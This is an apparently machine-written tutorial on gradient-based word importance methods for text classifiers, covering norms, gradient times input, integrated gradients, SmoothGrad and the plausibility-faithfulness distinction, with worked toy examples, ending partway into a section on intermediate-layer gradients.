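# Gradient-based word importance in text classifiers and its agreement with human judgement

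## What it means to ask a classifier which words mattered

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, or classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to pick out abusive comments, and researchers often practise on film reviews, where the task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the film. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which calculate their answers using a very large number of adjustable settings. A training procedure tunes these settings on examples until most of the answers are right. Nobody writes rules such as "if the review contains *wonderful*, lean towards positive", so there is no list of rules that shows how the classifier treats each word.

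Word importance methods are meant to recover some of that missing information. Given one text and one prediction, such a method returns an importance score for each word, a number meant to measure how much the word mattered. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights. Gradient-based methods compute the scores by applying calculus to the network. Whether the highlighted words are the ones a person would point to is a separate question from whether they are the ones the network used, and researchers have often confused the two.

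### From a review to a score

Take a one-line film review: *A slow but wonderful film from Spielberg.*

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while a rare one may be split into several pieces. For simplicity, we assume that each of the seven words here is one token. Because a network computes with numbers, it replaces each token with a token embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token at the network's input. Real embeddings often contain several hundred numbers. Training usually adjusts them along with the rest of the network, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings.

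The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones. In most designs, the layers also mix information between positions, which is how "but" can soften the effect of "slow". After a few layers, the vector at the position of "wonderful" also contains information about the neighbouring words.

The network's final output is a logit, or raw score, for each class. Suppose the review gets 2.1 for "positive" and −1.3 for "negative". A fixed formula converts the two logits into probabilities that add up to one, giving "positive" about 97%. The difference between logits and probabilities affects explanations, because the probability of "positive" can rise merely because the logit for "negative" fell.

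### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "wonderful" to "awful", but a word's embedding can be changed by small amounts because it consists of ordinary numbers.

Suppose the embedding of "wonderful" had only three numbers, and raising the first by 0.01 while keeping everything else fixed raised the positive logit from 2.10 to 2.13. The logit changes three times as fast as the input, so the rate for that number is 3. If the same increase in the second number lowers the logit by 0.01, its rate is −1. If changing the third has no effect, its rate is 0. The gradient for "wonderful" is the list of these rates, (3, −1, 0). Strictly, each rate is the limit as the change in the input shrinks to zero. If the rates for "from" are all close to zero, small changes to its embedding hardly affect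 the prediction, and a gradient method will give it a low score. In a real model, each token has several hundred rates, and different ways of combining them into one score give different highlights.

Back-propagation, the procedure used to train networks, makes it unnecessary to nudge the numbers one by one. It works backwards from the output to find the rate of change for every setting. To explain a prediction, one keeps the settings fixed and carries the same calculation back to the embeddings. One forward pass and one backward pass give the rates for every token in the review. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that this takes a single line of code in a standard programming framework.

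A gradient measures only how the classifier's output responds to very small changes in the input. When the classifier gives its answer a probability near 1, such changes may barely affect the output. The gradient is then close to zero for every word, including the words that led to the answer.

### Other ways to score a word

Gradients have several rivals, and the later comparisons make little sense without them.

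When a layer mixes information between positions, it computes attention weights, which set the share each position takes from each of the others. One can read a large weight as a sign of importance. Bastings and Filippova object that the vectors being weighted may already contain information from other words, so a large weight at the position of "wonderful" need not reflect the importance of "wonderful" itself. They add that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, whereas a gradient follows the whole path from input to output. The 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* compared attention weights with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving words out.

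The most direct approach is occlusion, which means removing or masking a word and running the classifier again to see how its output changes. If the positive logit falls from 2.1 to 0.4 without "wonderful", the word scores 1.7. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a similar method to score words in film reviews and found that some scores were negative, meaning that the classifier did better without the word.

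Deleting one word at a time can miss words whose effects overlap. If either "wonderful" or "Spielberg" is enough for a positive classification, removing only one changes very little, and both look unimportant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by taking a weighted average of what a word adds to every possible selection of the other words. Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out the mathematics in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Our seven-word review needs 64 selections for each word, and the number doubles with every word added, so Shapley sampling uses a random sample of them.

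LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the review with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the model's weights as the word scores. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs.

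These methods can score the same word very differently, even when the classifier and the sentence stay the same. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from one gradient method, a middling score from another, and the lowest from a third gradient method and from LIME. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate actors' names with good reviews could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method used.

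### Plausibility and faithfulness

Asking people which highlighted words look right measures an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people consider the reason. It does not measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility slightly more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people, but in research on word scores it usually means agreement with human choices.

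A classifier can rely on a word that does not itself make a film review positive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use Spielberg's name as their leading example. Many of his films get good reviews, so the name appears mostly in positive ones, and a classifier can learn to treat it as praise. They call such a word spurious. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help decide the label, as "wonderful" does. To tell the difference, they look for near-identical contexts with another word in the same position. They pair a line praising the direction of "spielberg" with a similar line about the direction of "kevin". Both are positive, so the name did not make the first one positive. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports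 that a neural classifier also associates "Spielberg" with genuinely positive words.

Suppose our classifier reached its 97% mainly because of "Spielberg". A faithful explanation would then have to highlight that word. Most people would instead choose "wonderful" as the reason for the label, and would consider the director's name a poor reason to call the review positive. The faithful explanation therefore rightly scores badly on plausibility. An explanation that highlighted "wonderful" would look better, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the director's name, which could lead it to label negative reviews of his films as positive.

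In a real case of the same kind, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction pointed to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it picked out words that nobody would have marked as reasons, which exposed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

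An explanation can just as easily be plausible without being faithful. A program that ignored the classifier and highlighted every word in a dictionary of praise and blame would agree with people fairly well on film reviews, but its highlights would give no information about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that learns from reasons written by people and then writes its own in prose. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

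Plausibility may still matter because it could help users. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) assume that explanations closer to human reasoning are easier to follow, though they accept that agreement does not prove an explanation right. Bastings and colleagues allow that highlights that merely look sensible may also speed up work such as annotating texts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), however, treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because an explanation can persuade whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. The value of plausibility also depends on the user. A developer looking for faults needs faithfulness above all, and plausibility can get in the way.

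When gradient scores disagree with human judgement, the method may have misidentified the words the model used, or the model may have used words that people would not. Agreement is also ambiguous, though less obviously, because it supports the method only if there is separate reason to think that the model relied on the words people chose.

### Where gradient explanations came from

Gradients were used to explain individual decisions before they were applied to text. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) complained that existing techniques mostly showed which inputs mattered across a whole dataset, and that only decision trees could explain an individual case. They proposed using the gradient of the class probability at that case. One of their demonstrations separates a species of iris from two others. The explanations for those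 two differ because one has smaller petals than the target species and the other has larger petals, a contrast that a single dataset-wide ranking of features would not show. They also recognised the method's main weakness, which is that the gradient is zero in the middle of a cluster, where the probability peaks, and so gives no direction. They warned that the gradients explain the model, which may not have captured the truth.

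Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. In a linear classifier, the weight on a pixel shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but a linear function can approximate the network close to a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the raw class score, not the probability, coloured each pixel by the size of its gradient, and called the result a saliency map. Occlusion reached image networks at about the same time, when *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered up parts of a picture and tracked the classifier's output.

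Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, soon adapted the saliency map to text, using film reviews from IMDB. They took a large gradient to mean that a small change to the word would change the score a lot. They wanted to extract the sentences that best summed up a review, and they checked the result by giving only those sentences to a second classifier. This tests whether the sentences carry the sentiment, which is not quite the same as whether the first classifier depended on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, then used gradients to study how networks build the meaning of a sentence. They noted that the basic unit in language is a word's whole vector, whereas in vision it is a single pixel. They also warned that first derivatives are only a rough guide to what each word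 contributes.

### What counts as evidence

Most of the evidence on agreement with people comes from human rationales, the words that a person marked as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven such datasets, including film reviews, so that researchers could compare methods on the same material. Rationales give a clear target, but they test only plausibility. As DeYoung and colleagues say, a match does not establish that the model used those words.

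Researchers can also compare importance scores with eye-tracking data, which doesn't require asking readers for their reasons. They record fixation duration, the total time a reader's eyes rest on each word. This is still evidence about people, and it is less direct than a rationale because readers linger on long or unfamiliar words even when those words don't affect their judgement.

In other experiments, people see the highlights and do a task, such as judging whether the classifier is right. These experiments can show that an explanation is useful, but they cannot show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when they saw punctuation highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though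 the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the model or its input. They usually delete the top-scoring words and check whether the prediction changes. But a review with words missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may shift because the text is odd and not because an important word is gone. Bastings and colleagues avoid much of this problem by inserting made-up tokens that determine the label. They train a classifier on the altered data along with the original, confirm that it has learned to use the tokens, and then check whether each method ranks those tokens at the top. The right answer is therefore known in advance, but the shortcut is simpler than many that classifiers learn on their own.

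Large language models can also classify a review and then list the words that mattered, which is called a self-explanation. A sensible list is not by itself evidence that the model relied on those words, so researchers have to test it in the same ways as any set of highlights.

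## How gradient scores for words are computed

A gradient contains one rate of change for every number in a token's embedding, but highlighting a word requires a single score. To compute it, researchers choose which of the classifier's outputs to differentiate and how to reduce each token's rates to one number. Some also average gradients over many altered versions of the text instead of using the gradient at the actual text. These choices can reverse the ranking of the words. In the "eastwood" example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient's length gave the highest score, and the same gradient's product with the word's embedding gave one of the two lowest.

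### A straight-line approximation

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by approximating the network as a linear function near a given image, with the gradient as its weights. Li and colleagues applied the same argument to text.

Let e stand for the embeddings of a text, joined into one long vector, and S(e) for the score of the class in question. A first-order Taylor expansion keeps only the straight-line part of S:

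S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e

Here w is the gradient at the actual text, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the embeddings change by a small amount δ, the class score changes by about w · δ. Li and colleagues use the absolute value of each entry of w as the importance of the matching embedding number. When this value is large, a small change to that number would change the class score a lot.

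The approximation w · δ is reliable only for small changes to a word's embedding. Deleting a word, or swapping "wonderful" for "awful", changes the embedding a lot, so the approximation may be badly wrong. Yet people tend to read a word's score as a measure of what the word contributed, which is closer to the effect of removing the word than to the effect of changing its embedding slightly.

### The first heatmaps, and a failure

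Li and colleagues tried the method on three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentiment-labelled sentences from film reviews. All three networks process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it as a vector. The first is a plain recurrent network. The second, an LSTM, adds gates that control what enters and stays in the summary, and the third combines two LSTMs that process the sentence in opposite directions. The networks separated positive from negative sentences with 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% accuracy, in that order. Each embedding had 60 numbers, and the heatmaps showed all 60 importance values for each word, so readers had to judge by eye which words stood out.

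For "I hate the movie", the gradient scores for "hate" were high in all three networks. The two-way LSTM's scores were the most concentrated on that word, with almost nothing on the others, and the plain network's were the least concentrated. The same happened when the sentence continued with "that I saw last night". The plain network's scores were too high for words unrelated to sentiment, but "hate" still stood out even though it was seven or eight computation steps from the output.

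The method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For the plain network, the heatmap emphasised "the plot is interesting" and gave no credit to "I hate the movie". A reader would conclude that the network had forgotten the first half of the sentence. But it classified the sentence as very negative, which was correct. Li and colleagues then gave it "though the plot is interesting" by itself, and it confidently answered positive. The negative answer must therefore have come from the first clause, where the heatmap showed almost nothing. (The LSTM's heatmap emphasised the first clause, and the two-way LSTM's emphasised parts of both.)

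Li and colleagues suggest that the network may be too nonlinear for first derivatives to capture. This failure is more informative than the successes because running the second clause alone tested what the network was using, while a heatmap with a bright "hate" only matches what English readers expect.

### From a vector to one number

Suppose the gradient for "wonderful" is (3, −1, 0), as in the earlier example, and the gradient for "slow" in the same review is (1.5, −1.5, −1.5). The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, which gives 4 for "wonderful" and 4.5 for "slow". The L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which gives 3.16 for "wonderful" and 2.60 for "slow". The two norms therefore rank the words' importance in opposite orders.

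The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the class score can change when the word's embedding moves a small distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the corresponding maximum when each number in the embedding can move up or down by the same small amount. The direction that changes the class score fastest may not lead towards any real word, and neither norm accounts for this. Both norms also lack a sign, so a word that supports the class and a word that counts against it can get equal importance scores.

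Some researchers take the plain mean of the entries instead. That gives 0.67 for "wonderful" and −0.5 for "slow", which looks like useful information about direction. But the mean only measures what happens when all the numbers in the embedding rise together, and there is no reason why that direction should correspond to anything in the language. Large positive and negative entries also cancel, so a token with gradient (5, −5, 0) would score zero. (The mean of the *absolute* values has neither problem. It is just the L1 norm divided by the number of entries, and it ranks words identically.)

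Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared the L1 norm with the plain sum, which ranks tokens in the same order as the plain mean. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest scores, retrained the model on the masked texts and measured how far its performance fell. The L1 norm was better at finding tokens that the model needed, and they suspect that cancellation weakened the sum. Atanasova and colleagues report the mean and L2 versions of each gradient method separately instead of choosing one in advance. The version that best finds the tokens a model needs need not be the one that agrees best with human judgement.

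When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, their scores must also be combined into one. Suppose "Spielberg" becomes two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, while "wonderful" is one token with a score of 1.2. Adding the pieces gives "Spielberg" 1.6 and ranks it first, while taking the larger piece gives it 0.9 and ranks it second. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, take the maximum. With norms, which are never negative, adding favours rare words because they have more pieces. With signed scores that are supposed to add up to a total, adding is the natural choice because it preserves that total.

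### Which output to differentiate

A classifier has a score for each class, so a token can have a different importance for each. The predicted and correct classes differ only when the classifier is wrong, and someone looking for the cause of the mistake will usually want the gradient of the predicted class. Wiegreffe and colleagues used that gradient, while Li and colleagues, Atanasova and colleagues, and Chiang and Lee used the gradient of the correct class. Using the correct class makes some sense for comparisons with people, who marked words as reasons for the correct label, but on misclassified texts the gradient scores then explain an answer that the model did not give.

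The choice between logits and probabilities is more complicated. Take first a classifier with two classes and a single output z, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient of the probability is

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every token in the text, so it shrinks all the scores by the same proportion without changing their order, whether they are norms or signed scores. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.03 at p = 0.97. Highlights based on probabilities can therefore look much fainter for a confident prediction, unless the software rescales them for each text.

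With a separate logit for each class, the softmax function produces the probabilities, and the other logits enter the calculation. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative, which one can write as

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k)

To get the gradient of the probability of class c, one takes the gradient of c's logit, subtracts the average gradient of all the logits (weighted by their probabilities), and multiplies the result by the probability of c. A word that raises every logit equally can have a large logit gradient, but its probability gradient is zero because it doesn't favour any class. This can happen even with two classes if each has its own logit, as in the Spielberg review. The problem does not arise with a single sigmoid output because, as Tixier (2017) points out in *Notes on Deep Learning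 for NLP*, this is equivalent to a two-class softmax with one logit fixed at zero.

Lerma and Lucas argue for using gradients of probabilities instead of logits, because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the input. Two training runs could therefore produce classifiers that give identical probabilities for every nearby input but have very different logit gradients, and so different highlights. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred logits because they wanted to generate images typical of a class, and using the raw score kept the other classes from influencing the result. That influence is useful when the purpose is to explain why a review was classified as positive and not negative, since the explanation requires comparing the two classes.

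Experiments on images do not settle whether to use probabilities or logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a similar formula for Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps from a later layer of an image network, and argues that using probabilities removes regions that belong to another class. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods which average gradients along a path did better with logits, although Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for those methods. Its results for plain gradients fluctuated.

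A third option is to differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Li and colleagues derive their method from the class score but describe their heatmaps as derivatives of the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient ranks tokens in the same order as the probability gradient and also shrinks when the classifier is confident and right. Denil and colleagues used the loss with the label inverted, which prevents this shrinking. With a sigmoid output and p = 0.97, the true label multiplies the class score's gradient by a factor of 0.03 in size, and the inverted label by 0.97.

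### Gradient times input

Denil and colleagues wanted a derivative with respect to the word itself. A network looks up a word's embedding by multiplying its table of embeddings by a vector that has a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. One can differentiate the output with respect to that 1, as though the word could be slightly more or slightly less present. The result is the dot product of the gradient g with the embedding x:

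gradient times input = g · x

Gradient times input takes one backward pass, like the plain gradient. Denil and colleagues took the absolute value of the score, but most later work keeps the sign. A positive score means that making the word's embedding slightly longer, without changing its direction, would raise the class score.

A small example shows how much the embedding adds. Consider a classifier whose embeddings have two numbers, the first for positive sentiment and the second for negation. The text is "not good film", with embeddings (0, 1) for "not", (1, 0) for "good" and (0.1, 0) for "film". Let s be the sum of the first numbers and n the sum of the second, and let the score for "positive" be

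f = s(1 − 2n)

Without a negation, n = 0 and the score f is s. One "not" makes n = 1 and flips the sign. Here s = 1.1 and n = 1, so f = −1.1, and the classifier correctly classifies the phrase as negative.

Raising the first number of any token raises s, and f changes at the rate 1 − 2n = −1. Raising the second number raises n, and f changes at the rate −2s = −2.2. Every token therefore has the same gradient, (−1, −2.2). For "not", "good" and "film" alike, the L2 norm is about 2.42, the L1 norm is 3.2 and the mean is −1.6. No way of reducing the gradient to a single score can rank the words. The same is true of any classifier that starts by adding or averaging its embeddings, because the output then depends only on their total.

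Multiplying by the embeddings separates the words:

- "not": 0 × (−1) + 1 × (−2.2) = −2.2
- "good": 1 × (−1) + 0 × (−2.2) = −1
- "film": 0.1 × (−1) + 0 × (−2.2) = −0.1

In this case, each word's gradient score is exactly the difference between the classifier's score with the word and without it. Without "not", the classifier's score is 1.1, so the word lowers it by 2.2. Without "good" it is −0.1, a difference of −1, and without "film" it is −1, a difference of −0.1. After "not", "good" counts against a positive classification, so "not good film" scores lower than "not film".

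*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient times input matches deletion for every linear model, where deleting a word means setting its embedding to zero. The classifier above is not linear, but its score changes linearly when the embedding of one of these three words is scaled down to zero and the other two stay fixed. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that, in general, gradient times input keeps only the first-order term for a feature, while deletion (occlusion) also includes the feature's own higher-order terms. If the embedding of "film" were (0.1, 0.5), its two numbers would interact. Gradient times input would then give it −1.3, but deleting it would change the score by only −1.2. In a deep network the gap can be much larger.

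Multiplying the gradient by the input can hide features that matter to the classifier. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as zero, the method can never highlight a black ball, even when an image classifier recognises it, because zero times any gradient is zero. Similarly, a token whose embedding is close to zero will get a low score even if the classifier is very sensitive to it. The multiplication also doesn't always help in practice. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that plain gradients did about as well as gradient times input in their masking test.

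### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network that uses it can compute a function f(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so a gradient method gives x a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0. This problem, called saturation, remains if the gradient is multiplied by the input, since 2 × 0 is 0.

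Text can produce the same effect. Suppose "wonderful" and "superb" each add 1 to a signal that is capped at 1. Together they add up to 2, so a small change to either word leaves the signal at 1, and both gradients are zero. Deleting one word also changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Something like this may explain the plain network's blank heatmap at "I hate the movie", though Li and colleagues did not test for it.

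The factor p(1 − p) at a sigmoid output shrinks every word's score by the same proportion, and taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability removes it. Saturation in an earlier layer, however, can reduce the scores of particular words to zero while leaving others unchanged, and it affects logit gradients too.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoid the problem by looking at more than one point. One chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x. The score for the i-th input number is

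IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i over all points on the line

A token's score is the sum of the results for the numbers in its embedding. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The words "wonderful" and "superb" each get a score of ½.

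It is no accident that these scores add up correctly. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues prove this from the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Gradient times input does not guarantee completeness. Its scores for "not good film" add up to −3.3, three times the classifier's output, so one cannot treat them as shares of that output.

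For the same phrase, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every token averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the phrase's embeddings. At a fraction α of the way along, s = 1.1α and n = α, so the gradient for every token is (1 − 2α, −2.2α). Its average over the line is (0, −1.1). The dot product of this average with each token's embedding is −1.1 for "not" and 0 for "good" and "film". These scores sum to −1.1, which equals f for the phrase because f is zero at the baseline.

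"Good" gets a zero because its effects along the line cancel out. In the first half, the negation is still weak and "good" raises the classifier's score. In the second half, it lowers the score by the same amount. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added, happen to give the same three numbers here, since "good" adds 1 if it comes before "not" and subtracts 1 if it comes after. The two methods can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

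### The choice of baseline

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has that embedding, so the baseline is not a text the classifier could receive. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, which makes zero a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Other researchers use the average embedding or the embedding of a special token, such as the padding, unknown-word or mask token. Any token identical to its baseline automatically gets a score of zero.

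Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the baseline has a score near zero, but they warn that this is not enough. For example, suppose the toy classifier's baseline keeps "not" and sets only the other two tokens to zero. Its score is still 0, because s = 0. But n is now 1 all along the line, so the word scores are 0 for "not", −1 for "good" and −0.1 for "film". They again add up to −1.1, so both sets of scores are complete, but they differ for every word because the first baseline is an empty text and the second is "not" alone.

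Computers approximate the average by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points, with one backward pass for each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum and using more points if it is too far from the correct value. For "not good film", their summation formula gives −1.21 with 20 points and −1.122 with 100, against a true value of −1.1. With a single point, which is the real input, the formula becomes gradient times input.

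Integrated gradients are also more sensitive than plain gradients to the choice between logits and probabilities, even with a single sigmoid output. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token at any one point, but it changes along the line, so it gives some points more weight than others. In the example, using the probability of "positive" raises the score of "good" only slightly, from 0 to about +0.007, because the factor is smaller in the second half of the line, where "good" counts against the class. But in experiments with sigmoid classifiers, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice made a difference for integrated gradients and hardly any for the other gradient methods, as expected from the formula.

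### Smoothed gradients

Saturation makes gradients too small. They can also be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image so slightly that nobody could see the change, and found that the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. If so, the gradient at the exact input is partly an accident of where that input happens to lie. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

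smoothed gradient = (1/N) × Σ_j g(x + noise_j)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. It reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with other methods, including integrated gradients.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly that the pictures look better. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. This tests plausibility. As they acknowledge, the cleaner pictures could reflect the network more accurately, or they could hide something true but messy about it. According to a later analysis, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises, SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient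 of the prediction function, contrary to the original explanation of how it works.

Embeddings have no fixed range like that of pixels, so applying the method to text requires another way to set the noise level. One also has to choose whether to average the gradients before or after taking their norm. Chiang and Lee take the L2 norm for each noisy copy and then average the norms. If a token's gradient is (1, 0) in one copy and (−1, 0) in another, this gives 1, which shows that the classifier is sensitive to the token. Averaging the vectors first would give 0, because the sensitivity has no consistent direction. Chiang and Lee also reduce integrated gradients to a norm, which discards the signs, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output. Papers that report "integrated gradients" may therefore have measured different things.

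Smoothing would not help with "not good film". The output for every noisy copy still depends only on the sums, so the three tokens have the same gradient in each copy and therefore the same average gradient.

### Comparing the scores

The table collects the results for "not good film", along with the number of backward passes each method needs.

| Measure | "not" | "good" | "film" | Total | Backward passes |
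|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | no meaning | 1 |
| Gradient times input | −2.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | 1 |
| Deleting the word | −2.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | none |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | usually 20 to 300 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline keeps "not" | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | usually 20 to 300 |
| Smoothed gradient | tie | tie | tie | no meaning | about 50 |

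Deletion needs no backward passes, but it needs one forward pass for each word plus one for the full text, so a long review takes much more computation than a tweet. The runs for integrated and smoothed gradients are independent of one another, so a computer can process many of them at once. The extra computation is rarely a serious obstacle for a single text, but it adds up over a dataset of tens of thousands of reviews.

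The rows differ because they measure different quantities. The norm measures how sharply the output could respond if a word's embedding moved slightly in the most effective direction. Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing the word while keeping the rest. Integrated gradients divide the difference in output between this text and a chosen baseline among the words. For "good", gradient times input gives −1 because removing the word from the finished phrase raises the score by 1, while integrated gradients give 0 because the word's effects cancel out along the path from an empty text to the full phrase. Both values are correct. Two methods that disagree about a word in a real network may likewise both be correct.

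## Gradients at intermediate representations

A gradient at the embeddings measures how the class score responds to each token before the network mixes information across tokens. Back-propagation also computes gradients at every later layer, so researchers can score token positions at intermediate layers, single attention weights, or whole components. These scores take almost no extra computation, but they are harder to interpret because a later vector combines information from several words.

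### A score at every layer

Let h^0 stand for the embeddings of a text, h^1 for the intermediate representations after the first layer, and so on. Let g^l be the gradient of the class score with respect to h^l. The chain rule connects the gradients of neighbouring layers:

g^(l−1) = (∂h^l/∂h^(l−1))ᵀ g^l

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of the rate of change of each number in one layer with respect to each number in the layer before. Back-propagation starts with the gradient at the last layer and multiplies by one Jacobian after another until it reaches the embeddings, computing each product without writing out the whole table. One backward pass therefore produces the gradient at every layer, and the programmer only has to save them.

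The score of position i at layer l is then computed in the same ways as for an embedding, as either the gradient norm, ‖g_i^l‖, or the dot product of the gradient and the intermediate representation, g_i^l · h_i^l.

Consider "not good film" again, with the same embeddings of two numbers, s for positive sentiment and n for negation: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.1, 0). This time the classifier has a middle layer that holds one number for each position, which is the word's own sentiment with the sign flipped if the previous word is a negation:

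h_i = s_i (1 − 2n_(i−1))

The score for "positive" is the sum of these numbers. Because "good" follows "not", its position holds −1. The total is −0.9, so the classifier correctly calls the phrase negative. The gradient at the middle layer is 1 for every position, so its norm cannot rank them, but the dot products differ:

| Position | Number at the middle layer | Gradient times that number | Gradient times input at the embeddings |
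|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| "good" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "film" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The word "not" has the largest effect of the three words at the embeddings but scores zero at the middle layer. Both columns are correct, because by the middle layer the network has already combined "not" with "good" and stored the result at the position of "good". A reader shown highlights based on that layer would wrongly conclude that "not" played no part.

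### How far the words mix

A real network mixes words many times over. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, a widely used language model with twelve layers. BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which every layer uses attention to combine information from different positions. For each position j, they computed the Jacobian of its intermediate representation with respect to each token's embedding x_i, took the norm, and converted the norms into shares:

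share of token i = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / (sum of the same norm over all tokens)

In the toy classifier, the norms for the position of "good" are 2 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film", so two thirds of the information at that position comes from "not".

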